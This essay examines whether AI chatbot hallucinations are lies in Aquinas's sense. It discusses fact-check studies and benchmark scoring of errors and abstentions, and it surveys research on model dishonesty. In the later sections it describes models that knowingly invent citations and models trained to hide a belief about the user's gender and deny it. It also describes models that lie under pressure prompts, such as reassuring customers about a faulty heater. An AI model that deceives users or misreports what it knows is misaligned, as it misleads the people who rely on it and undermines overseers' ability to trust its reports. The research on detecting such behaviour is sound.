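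Choosing better documents solves only part of the problem. An essay in Public Discourse discusses chatbots for Catholics, such as Magisterium AI, that draw on official Church teaching. A user who trusts those texts need not worry much about errors in them, but the program can still misreport them. According to the essay, Magisterium AI answered yes when asked whether it could give false answers, and added that it could sometimes "misrepresent Church teaching".

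### Four kinds of error and how people check them

Wrong facts are the most familiar kind of error. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok) the same 22 questions every day. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report on the results, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were generally right. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On 4 August Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result wrongly included that day.

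Testers usually check facts against an answer key, and the key can be wrong. A key from June 2026 would have listed Starmer, so a tester using it in August would have marked Burnham as an error. Some questions also have more than one reasonable answer. Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy. It counted 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, as right and 2022 as wrong. A fan who assumed the question was about the men's team would have said 1966.

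A grader can also mistake a difference of wording for an error. In *Lying*, Aquinas considers the objection that the Gospel writers must have said something false, because they report the same conversations in different words. He replies, following Augustine, that meaning matters rather than wording, and that people who recall the same thing in different words are not lying. A program that requires an exact match with the answer key checks only the wording. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that an answer may fail such a match only because the key leaves out a valid alternative, so the failure does not establish a hallucination.

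An invented source is a reference to a work that does not exist. The essay in Public Discourse describes a list of articles on abortion in which some entries pair real authors with fake titles. A reader can check a reference by looking for the work in a catalogue or on the publisher's website. A search may miss an obscure pamphlet that does exist, so a missing entry is strong evidence of invention but not proof. Checking only how the reference looks is less reliable. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, uses language models to grade AA-Briefcase, its test of office work. Under the instructions in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the graders judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well-formed. They never receive the cited files, so they can hardly do more, but an invented reference with a plausible title and page number would pass.

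A claim can be true even if the source cited for it is invented. If a chatbot writes that the Thames froze over in 1814 and cites a book that nobody wrote, it is right about the river and wrong only about the book.

Other errors concern a document the user has supplied. A tenant uploads her lease and asks for a summary, and the summary includes permission to keep a dog, which the lease doesn't mention. "The lease allows a dog" is false, but "You can keep a dog" may be true if her landlord doesn't mind. Researchers who count unfaithful output as hallucination would include both statements.

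Checking such a claim requires reading the document, and some graders don't have it. In GDP.pdf, another test that Artificial Analysis runs, the language model that grades an answer is given the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the long documents behind them, so it can catch only the mistakes that a criterion covers. For Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, Artificial Analysis compares each piece of work with its source documents and gives no credit to one that contains a "material hallucination". "Material" presumably has the legal sense here, important enough to matter, and not Aquinas's.

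Some misleading answers contain no false sentences. On a Friday, a visitor asks a chatbot whether she can see the town museum tomorrow, and it replies, "The museum opens at ten on Saturdays." That is the normal timetable, but the museum will be closed this Saturday for repairs. A grader who compared the sentence with the timetable would mark it correct. To catch the mistake, the grader has to ask what the visitor would reasonably conclude from the reply.

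Aquinas discusses a human case of this sort, in which Abraham told people that his wife Sarah was his sister. This was true, because they had the same father. Following Augustine, Aquinas holds that Abraham wished to hide the truth without telling a lie. On this view, what his hearers inferred does not make the sentence false. But by Brower's idea of indirect assertion, Abraham may also have indirectly asserted that Sarah was not his wife, which was false. Likewise, the museum answer is true if we count only the sentence, but it includes a false statement if we also count what the sentence conveys, supposing that a machine can convey anything.

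### How a benchmark counts an abstention

A model can also reply that it does not know, which researchers call abstaining. If it abstains on the poet's birthplace, it has said nothing false about the poet. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, score abstentions in different ways, and the scoring method can change which model ranks highest.

Artificial Analysis designed another test, AA-Omniscience, with this in mind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short expert questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than a wrong answer. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract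 law?" became a question about a Privy Council case from 2020.

A language model then sorts the answers into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer key gives 24.8. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose the grading model because, of the models they tried, it agreed best with human graders, but it can still make mistakes. The answer "25" is hard to judge by Aquinas's standard because it is true as a round number but false as a figure to one decimal place.

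Let c be the number of correct answers, p of partially correct ones, i of incorrect ones and a of abstentions. The benchmark has three main measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered only partially, or declined to answer. It leaves out the questions the model got right, so it differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

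Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B answers 40, gets 24 right and 16 wrong, and abstains on the other 60.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers per question) | 70% | 24% | A |
| Errors per question | 30% | 16% | B |
| Errors per answer | 30% | 40% | A |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 100% | 21% | B |
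| Net score (AA-Omniscience) | 40 | 8 | A |

Model B produces about half as many false answers as Model A, but only because it answers less often. When it does answer, it is wrong more often. So a user deciding whether to believe a particular answer should look at errors per answer, while somebody worried about how many falsehoods circulate should look at errors per question.

By this formula, any model that always gives a full answer scores 100% if it makes even one mistake, so Model A's hallucination rate of 100% doesn't show how often it is wrong. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would also score 100%.

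The net score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues let each wrong answer cancel one right answer, but they acknowledge that this is a choice. If the penalty were x points, Model A would score 70 − 30x and Model B would score 24 − 16x, so Model B would overtake Model A only when x was more than about 3.3. Both scores would then be below zero, and a model that abstained on every question would beat them both. Jackson and colleagues point out that even with their own penalty, such a model would have come fourth among the 36 they tested, since only three scored above zero.

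*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts an abstention as accurate if the model lacked the evidence to answer, and counts any answer given without that evidence as a hallucination. If neither model had the evidence to answer the 60 questions on which Model B abstained, B's accuracy would rise to 84% and A's could not exceed 40%. A's answers to those questions would count as hallucinations even if some were true. Such a rate measures how often a model answers without evidence, which is closer to presenting a guess as knowledge than to material falsity.

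### Recent error rates

AA-Omniscience v1.1, the current version, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones, so v1.1 scores are not comparable with the 2025 scores. In November 2026, a different model led on each of the three measures, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, against 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

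If v1.1 keeps the 2025 formulas, as its descriptions suggest, we can estimate how many answers were false. Fable 5.1 got 68 of every 100 questions right and its net score is 22 points lower, so it got about 22 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59 right and 5 wrong, which means it abstained or gave a partial answer on more than a third of the questions. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is about 69%, or 22 of the 32 questions it did not get right. At least two thirds of its answers were right, though someone who saw only the hallucination rate might think most were false. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not among the top three for net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

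Journalists can easily confuse these measures. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes Carbon as "the least likely to hallucinate". Carbon had the best net score, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate as the benchmark defines it.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on entities from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. It sorts each response as aligned with the description of the entity, hallucinated or abstained. Two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were aligned on the same share of questions, 38.80%, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. Llama also made fewer errors per answer, about 44% against 60% for Gemma, so it seems to have abstained on the right questions. The paper also warns against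 abstaining too often, since GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer nearly half of the questions.

AI companies report similar figures in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. *ECLeKTic*, a question set from Google, draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when researchers collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of these questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. This was the lowest error rate among the models compared, but if all the other replies were right, the model was wrong on about 27% of the questions it did answer.

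A later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, moved in the other direction. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. With a smaller penalty for wrong answers, it might have scored higher than Mythos 5. People would probably prefer Mythos 5.1 for a pub quiz but not for looking up a drug dose.

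Rates also depend heavily on the questions. AA-Omniscience tests facts that only an expert would know, while Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam uses easy questions and tests whether a model gets them right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4%. Neither 68% nor 92.4% is the rate at which a chatbot states truths in ordinary use, because neither test is a fair sample of the questions people ordinarily ask. Asking a question only once can also give a misleading result. In Full Fact's test, several chatbots answered the football question with 2025 on some days and 2022 on others.

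### What an error rate leaves out

To the extent that the answer keys and graders are reliable, most of these figures count material falsity, or only false sentences if machines don't make statements. For Aquinas, a statement can be a lie without being false, or false without being a lie, so a model's error rate cannot show how often it lies, even assuming machines can lie.

The same grading would not identify human liars. Graded only on the facts about the house and the shop, Brower's householder would be right and the woman at the closed shop wrong, although he lied and she did not.

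## Third question: was it said against the speaker's own mind?

Formal falsity, the will to say something false, separates Brower's householder from the woman at the closed shop. A register or timetable cannot show whether a hallucination is formally false, because the evidence has to come from the machine.

### Willing a falsehood and believing one

Formal falsity, the will to say something false, requires that the speaker takes the statement to be false and chooses to make it anyway. He doesn't have to be fond of falsehood, and usually he isn't. A boy who blames the wind for a window he broke would be glad if the wind had broken it. He wants to escape punishment, and he chooses a statement he knows to be false to do so. In Aquinas's terms, the escape is his end and the false statement is his object. Aquinas does recognise people who lie out of habit and enjoy lying, but in *Question 110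 Lying* they are only one of eight types that he takes over from Augustine.

Brower's schema emphasises the belief that the statement is false, but the word "asserts" still implies a choice, because Brower's asserter intends to express something. A father who absent-mindedly calls his son by the dog's name, Rex, believes that the boy is not called Rex. He hasn't lied, because he never meant to express that the boy is called Rex.

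We rarely need to separate the belief from the intention with people, but we do with a machine. Researchers can get some idea of what a model "believes" by asking it the same thing in other ways, but it is much harder to find anything like an intention to express. Anyone who applies only the belief half of the schema will count every slip as a lie.

A speaker can also will to say something false without believing that what she says is false. A quiz contestant who has taken a bribe to lose might be asked for the capital of Australia, have no idea, and say "Sydney" in the hope that it is wrong. She has no belief that Sydney isn't the capital, so she doesn't fit Brower's schema, but she does will to say something false, which is how Aquinas words the definition. Similar cases arise with machines, because researchers often instruct a model to answer falsely. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the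 probability of lying as one minus the probability of a true answer given "lying intent". The intent comes from the prompt, which either tells the model to lie or makes a falsehood useful for some other goal. The definition covers only questions whose true answer the model knows, so it excludes cases like the bribed contestant's. But it places the will to say something false in instructions written by a person, and whether the model then has such a will of its own is disputed.

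### No intellect, no will

For Aquinas, only beings with an intellect have a will. In the first part of the *Summa* (question 59, article 1), he says that all things tend towards some good. Plants and stones do so without knowledge, and animals pursue the particular goods their senses show them. Only a being with an intellect can grasp what goodness is, and the will is the inclination that follows from this grasp. If he is right, a thing without an intellect cannot will to say something false.

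Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, applies this view of human nature to machines. He holds that intellect and free will are powers of the immaterial human soul, so nobody can develop them from purely material parts. He accepts that an AI system pursues goals, but says engineers impose these from outside. He calls this goal-seeking "teleonomy", a biologists' word for behaviour directed by the operation of a program. Even if training produces new dispositions that look like rudimentary purposes, he thinks they still derive from what the engineers put in.

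Tabaczek was asking whether AI can be virtuous. Our Sunday Visitor's *Only a human being can tell the truth*, a column about a Catholic chatbot, applies similar reasoning to truth-telling. According to the column, an AI model can be more or less accurate, but it can never intentionally tell the truth, because intention requires an act of the will. By the same reasoning it can never lie, and it would deserve neither moral credit for a correct birthplace nor blame for an invented one.

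This argument depends on what a machine is, so no evidence about what a machine does could count against it. It is as strong as its premises about the soul, and it leads to the same verdict in cases that most people would want to separate. One chatbot may invent a book because it has nothing better to offer. Another may write in its working notes that the book doesn't exist and then cite it to the user. Even someone who is sure that neither has a soul might want a word for the difference. Tabaczek leaves room for one by suggesting that we could speak of "artificial" or "machine" virtues in present-day systems, if we define each one carefully. His list includes truthfulness, as a part of justice. He doesn't discuss the vices, but if there can be machine truthfulness, there can presumably be a machine counterpart of the vice that Aquinas opposes to it.

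Aquinas also describes a kind of voluntariness that does not need a will in the full sense. In I-II, question 6, article 2, he asks whether irrational animals do anything voluntarily. For him, an act is voluntary if it comes from within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the end. A person has perfect knowledge of an end, which means she knows it as an end, can think about the means to it, and can decide whether to pursue it. A dog that sees a bone has imperfect knowledge. It perceives the bone and goes for it at once, without deliberating, so Aquinas calls its act voluntary in an imperfect sense.

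The dog's example shows that Aquinas recognised something between full human choice and the falling of a stone, and someone who thinks machines can lie might place chatbots there. But the dog knows the bone through its senses and wants it for itself, while on Tabaczek's account a machine's goals are not its own. A sceptic could question this contrast, especially for a system that works from camera images and pursues goals its developers didn't foresee.

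A machine with a dog's voluntariness could pursue things, and perhaps mislead people in doing so, but it could not lie. The dog is aware of the bone but does not consider how its act relates to an end. A liar has to be aware of how a sentence relates to the facts, and Aquinas reserves that comparison for reason. A plover that drags one wing as if it were broken can lead a fox away from its nest. Its act may be imperfectly voluntary, but it states nothing and so wills to state nothing false. Aquinas adds that praise and blame belong only to perfectly voluntary acts.

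### A functional counterpart

Someone who rejects or sets aside the Thomist premises can ask whether the output contradicts what the system otherwise treats as true, a question that experiments bear on. Treating something as true involves more than repeating it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that believes the capital of France is Paris. It says so when asked, and it also directs a traveller to Paris when he asks how to get from the south of France to the capital. They acknowledge the dispute over whether models believe things as people do. For their purposes, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure to lie.

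On this reading, the "mind" in *contra mentem* is whatever the system relies on. That is a translation of Aquinas that these researchers did not have in view. It leaves open whether the system must rely on the contrary belief at the moment it speaks. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a model as lying only if it knows in that context that it is lying. They note that some earlier researchers counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context.

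Aquinas's treatment of promises supports the stricter rule. A man who promises something he intends to do has not lied, even if he later changes his mind and breaks the promise, because his words matched his intention when he spoke. Similarly, a chatbot's answer is not formally false merely because the same system would have said something else on another occasion. The contrary belief has to be active when the system gives the answer. Most of the difficulty in the experiments comes from this condition.

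### Asking again without pressure

The simplest test is to ask again in a neutral setting and compare the answers. Suppose a chatbot writing a tourist leaflet for Leeds says that the poet was born there, but in a fresh conversation it says Hull. It may have "believed" Hull all along and changed the answer to suit the leaflet. But a program that chooses its words partly at random could also give both answers without having any settled view.

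The tester has to ask the neutral question more than once to tell a lie from a guess. If the answer is Hull every time, the system has something that could pass for a belief, and the leaflet contradicts it. If the answers are Hull, Leeds, York and Hull, there is no belief for the leaflet to contradict. In that second case, a tester who stopped after the first answer would have taken Hull for the system's belief and mistaken the leaflet's guess for a lie.

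A model that always gives Hull as its answer may be repeating a popular mistake. If it also gives Hull in a leaflet about Hull, its words match its "mind" but not the facts.

### Wrong answers from a model that has the right one

Some hallucinations happen because the model never had the right answer, and others happen even though it did. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, set out to separate the two in three small models. They first collected six answers to each trivia question in a neutral setting, one using the most probable token at every step and five with some randomness. A question counted as unknown to that model if all six answers were wrong, and as known if all six were right. They left out the few questions in between.

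They then asked the models the known questions again in four altered settings. The mildest told the model to be factual and precise. Another phrased the request in the voice of a made-up character. A third told a story, with some typing errors, about a weak student called Bob who needs only half marks to pass a test. The last put three wrong answers before the question, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H. The models now got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong, and error rates were highest after the wrong answers.

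A year later, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, replaced that last setting with prompts that resemble ordinary requests and found error rates of 3% to 14% on known questions. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave "pentahedron" as the name for a solid with five flat faces, but answered "pentagon" when the prompt asked for information that was "fully correct and factual". To check that they had sorted the questions properly, they adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers, a technique known as steering. Steering corrected up to about a fifth of the errors on known questions, but fewer than one in twelve on unknown ones. We would expect this if the right answer was recoverable in the first group and mostly missing in the second.

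Most of these small models' errors come from ignorance. Llama-3.1-8B never correctly answered about 31 in every 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions. It knew the answers to 66, and under the ordinary-looking prompts it missed about 5% of those, or three or four questions. If it kept missing the 31, then only about one in ten of its errors were on questions whose answers it knew.

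Simhi and colleagues call that tenth "dishonest" hallucinations, a word they take from an earlier distinction between answers that depart from a model's beliefs and answers that are merely false. The word is too strong. It would make these hallucinations the machine's counterpart of lies, but a request for factual information gives a model no reason to hide that the solid is a pentahedron, and "pentagon" is the sort of word that comes out by mistake. The closest human case is the father who says "Rex". The models' errors were also inconsistent: of the questions that a model got wrong in either of two settings, it got only 29% to 47% wrong in both. If the models were concealing answers, we might expect them to conceal the same ones more often. By the rule of Cooney and colleagues, the experiment shows that the right answer was available in another context, but leaves open whether it influenced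 the model's answer in this one.

With larger models, a lack of knowledge explains fewer errors. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the passage leading up to it, supplied it in more than half of its gradable attempts. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly.

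A model that can finish a passage in its original setting may still be unable to recall the fact elsewhere. This result therefore doesn't show that the best models have nearly all the facts and go against their own minds about a quarter of the time. Similarly, many people who know the next line of a song while it is playing would fail if someone read them that line and asked what comes before it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests the reversed questions were generally no harder, so models could often recognise a name that they had failed to produce.

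Letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers also helps. Models designed to do this recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues compare this with having a word on the tip of one's tongue, though they don't claim that the processes are the same. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested a cue, the first token of the right answer. The cue fixed about 60% of the failures that writing out steps also fixed, and 27% to 34% of the others. Some of the second group may be lucky guesses, since the start of an answer narrows the choice even for a model that doesn't know it.

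Someone who blurts out the wrong name while trying to remember the right one has not lied, because he did not believe a different name was correct when he spoke. Most errors of recall seem to be like this. He may have spoken too soon, but the fifth question covers that.

The student who guesses "Sydney" in a firm voice is not lying by Aquinas's definition, which requires the will to state what is false. She hopes that she is right, unlike the contestant who took the bribe. Another sentence in Aquinas might seem to make her guess a lie. When he explains why every lie is a sin, he writes that it is unnatural for someone to signify in words "what he does not have in his mind", and the student does not have the judgement she states in her mind. But he is explaining there what is wrong with lying, which he has already defined two articles earlier.

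### The MASK benchmark

The tests so far compare answers that a model gave when it had no particular reason to say anything false. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, adds a reason. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples is built around a statement whose truth is known, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful. The model also gets the question three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no matters, two more questions check whether its answers are consistent. Another language model works out what each reply commits the first model to, and a program compares the results.

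Ren and colleagues designed MASK because many tests presented as measures of honesty were measuring knowledge. They call a model honest if its statement agrees with its belief, and accurate if its belief agrees with the facts. This looks much like Aquinas's distinction between formal and material falsity. The table applies both distinctions to some possible answers about the poverty rate. Its last column assumes that a consistent neutral answer counts as the model's mind and that the model means what it states.

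| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accurate, for MASK? | A lie, for MASK? | Materially false? | Formally false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 11.4% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 11.4% each time | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4% each time | 4% | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4% each time | 11.4% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Different each time | 4% | No belief | No | Yes | No |

Aquinas and MASK agree about lying in every row, including the fourth, where the model says something true against its own belief, as Brower's householder did. They differ about falsity because MASK measures the accuracy of the model's belief, while material falsity concerns its statement. In the second row, the model is therefore accurate by MASK's measure although what it said is false. The last row is probably the closest to an ordinary hallucination, and Ren and colleagues do not count it as a lie,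 because a model without a consistent belief has no such belief to contradict.

They tested 30 models that were prominent in early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). The second correlation may partly reflect the scoring, which counts a model as lying only if it has a consistent belief. Larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, so they have more chances to be counted as lying.

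MASK can mislead in other ways. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. A more basic problem is that the paper's definition of lying includes an intention to make somebody believe the statement, but the test doesn't check for one. Ren and colleagues say that this intention is built into the situations they wrote, though the scoring detects only a mismatch between two answers.

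The neutral answers also come from a different conversation. The researchers tried to avoid prompts that might change a model's belief, such as claims of new evidence, and they left out obvious fiction. But Cooney and colleagues warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the false belief that goes with it, so that what it says matches what it believes in that context. Ren and colleagues have some evidence against this. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they asked it whether its answers were true, in a way designed to take it out of its role. Excluding evasive answers, its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. That is reassuring, but a speaker who later sees that his words were false may not have seen it when he spoke.

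One group of examples avoids the problem of the separate conversation. *The MASK Benchmark* has six kinds of pressure prompt, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one in which the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. A company might tell its assistant that a heater has a fault and ask it to reassure customers. The researchers don't need to ask what the model believes, because the truth is in the same context as the falsehood. This is better evidence that the system spoke against the information it had, at least if it uses what it is given. It is less clear whose will is involved, since the company certainly willed the falsehood. Another kind of prompt asks for invented statistics, and its results look most like hallucinations. MASK records no belief if the model has no consistent figure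 of its own, and a lie if it has the right figure and supplies another, although the two invented numbers might be identical.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this text belongs to the same context as the answer, it can show whether the model held a contrary belief when it answered, which a second conversation can't. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model reports a small share of answers that it calls intentional hallucinations, where the reasoning contained signs that the model was aware of making something up. These occurred mainly when users asked for references and the model couldn't search the internet to check them.

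Cooney and colleagues produced such cases on purpose. They trained models to have a hidden behaviour, reason about it openly, and deny it in their answers. They made 13 of these "model organisms", or models with a deliberately built-in flaw. One invents plausible academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety. Another has a hidden belief that the user is a woman. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and answers with the feminine ending, *je suis allée*. Asked whether it believes the user is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows and should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

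In functional terms, this is one of the clearest cases so far of speech against one's own mind. The belief guides what the system does in one setting and appears in its reasoning in another, but its answer contradicts that belief. The researchers also tested whether the belief carried over to tasks outside the training examples, in which the user's gender mattered but nobody mentioned it. On average, models built on one underlying model acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those built on a newer one did so in 78%.

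A falsehood that researchers train into a model is not always a lie, though. Cooney and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. It lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex, with no sense that they are false. The team examined seven families of models that others had built to study lying, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs their supposed lies contradicted. Aquinas's habitual liar differs from a model that answers by reflex, because a habit inclines his will without replacing it.

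A model's written reasoning can mislead too, since the model also produces that text. Cooney and colleagues trained their models on examples that included reasoning, and they acknowledge that the written reasoning may not match the computation that leads to the answer. A model might write "I know that this is false" because the training examples contained such sentences. Another language model, which read the reasoning and judged whether the first had lied, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. But the researchers had made its task easier by removing examples whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. No experiment has yet avoided a further problem of circularity. Proving that a model believes the contrary of what it says already means detecting a lie, so researchers can test their methods only on lies that they can detect some other way.

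Looking inside the model has not solved this problem. Classifiers that read internal activity do well when a prompt tells a model to lie, but one classifier's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 on the trained models. A model may also have a contrary belief that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Sincere error is still the better guess in ordinary cases, because the reasoning of a model with no right answer to hide would also show no contrary belief.

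### Which hallucinations go against a mind

If the Thomist denial is right, no hallucination has formal falsity, so none is a lie. On the functional reading, most hallucinations also lack it. When a program with no settled answer invents a birthplace, the answer contradicts nothing that the program treats as true. When a program gives the same wrong birthplace every time because its training text had the wrong town, the answer agrees with what it treats as true. When a larger model has the fact somewhere in its parameters but can't retrieve it, or says "pentagon" for "pentahedron", the right answer exists, but nobody has shown that it was active when the model produced the wrong one.

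The two readings disagree about a much smaller group of cases. A model may note in its reasoning that it has no real source, and then give the user a title and a page number. This is a hallucination by a definition based only on the output, and OpenAI used the word for it. On the functional reading it is also formally false, if the reasoning accurately records what led to the answer. A Thomist would call it an imitation of a lie, or perhaps a machine lie in the qualified sense that Tabaczek allows for virtues. The verdict in these cases depends on whether a will can exist without an immaterial soul.

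Other outputs belong in the same dispute but are not hallucinations. The model that uses the feminine ending and then denies knowing the user's gender has not lost track of a fact, and neither has the assistant that reads about the faulty heater in its instructions and tells customers it is safe. Ren and colleagues separate lies from hallucinations for this reason, as does *Can LLMs Lie?*. The case in the fourth row of the table is even further from a hallucination. The model consistently gives the poverty rate as 4%, but under pressure it says 11.4%, the true figure. Someone checking for hallucinations would mark this answer correct, but Aquinas would call it a lie if he accepted that the model had a mind and a will.

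## Fourth question: was it meant to deceive?

If a chatbot gives a man the wrong time for the last train and he misses it, people might say the chatbot deceived him. That may be fair in everyday English, where "deceive" can cover anything that leaves someone with a false belief. But the third falsity Aquinas lists is an intention, the will to impress a falsehood on someone (*voluntas falsitatem imprimendi*).

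Intending to deceive someone and actually misleading them can each happen without the other. The woman who thinks the shop is open may send a neighbour on a wasted walk without meaning to. The boy who blames the wind for the broken window intends to deceive his father even if his father saw him throw the ball. The man's missed train therefore doesn't settle whether anyone or anything meant to deceive him. To answer yes, we have to find someone or something that aimed to make him believe something false.

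### Augustine's formula and Aquinas's definition

Augustine made this aim part of his account of lying. Austriaco quotes his formula that a lie is "false signification together with an intent to deceive". In the third chapter of *On Lying*, which The Logic Museum gives in Latin and English, Augustine places the liar's fault in his desire to deceive, whether or not he succeeds. A liar can fail because nobody believes him, or because what he says happens to be true. Augustine adds that in the second case the liar still deceives his listener to some extent, since the listener thinks the liar believes what he is saying. So an ordinary lie can produce two false beliefs, one about its subject and one about what the speaker believes.

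Aquinas can accept the line from Augustine that he cites in his own support, because Augustine says there that false statements made in order to deceive are lies, not that only such statements are. The passage about the liar's desire is harder for him. He answers it with the comparison to a heavy body, arguing that deception completes a lie but is not part of its definition.

Aquinas begins the article by saying that a moral act takes its kind from its object and its end. He doesn't ask why, if the liar's end is to deceive, that end doesn't help to define lying. His next article suggests an answer. There he sorts lies by their ends into harmful, useful and humorous ones, and says that these ends make the fault worse or lighter. He divides lying as such into saying more than the truth, as boasters do, and saying less. Whether someone lies to help a friend or to ruin one therefore doesn't affect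 whether it is a lie.

Commentators also disagree about which of Aristotle's causes the third falsity resembles. Brower compares it to an efficient cause, the source that brings a thing about. Austriaco says the liar is the efficient cause and deceiving the listener is the final cause, the goal of the act. Austriaco's reading fits the common idea that the purpose of a lie is to deceive, while Brower's keeps the connection with Aquinas's word *effective*. Freddoso's translation, *Lying*, has "falsity in the effect", which fits either reading. On any of these readings, someone has to be trying to produce the false belief.

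### A hearer whom nobody can deceive

If lying requires an intention to deceive, nobody can lie to a person he knows he cannot deceive. Brower defends Aquinas with a case of this kind. A guilty defendant believes that the judge and all the jurors know he is guilty, and that the court will convict him if and only if he admits the crime. He says "I am innocent". He can't be trying to make anyone believe it, because he thinks that is impossible. He says it to stay out of prison, and Brower thinks he has clearly lied.

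The case also counts against a weaker requirement that the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed. He held that a liar need not want his listener to believe the statement, but must intend to represent himself as believing it and to keep that intention hidden. The defendant cannot hope to hide that intention, since he thinks everyone in the courtroom knows that he knows what he did.

Someone could reply that the defendant has not asserted anything. On a popular view going back to the philosopher Paul Grice, asserting something means trying to give listeners a belief, or at least some evidence for one. Brower answers that the girl with the gum certainly seems to have told her parents something when she said no, though he admits that intuitions about such cases are debatable. Experiments have not settled the matter. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) reports that most people count such barefaced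 falsehoods as lies, which favours Aquinas. But they also say the speaker intended to deceive, which Aquinas's defenders deny.

*Don't be deceived*, a paper on barefaced lies, explains how those people could be right. It argues that the defendant can't deceive anyone in the room but may be trying to deceive the court as an institution, a hearer that philosophers have overlooked. It defends the idea that institutions have beliefs by pointing out that people talk this way all the time, for instance when they say what the CIA believes about North Korea. This is a good reply to the courtroom case, because the defendant does expect his words to affect what the court officially concludes. It is a weaker reply to the case of the girl, because her family probably has no official view about the gum.

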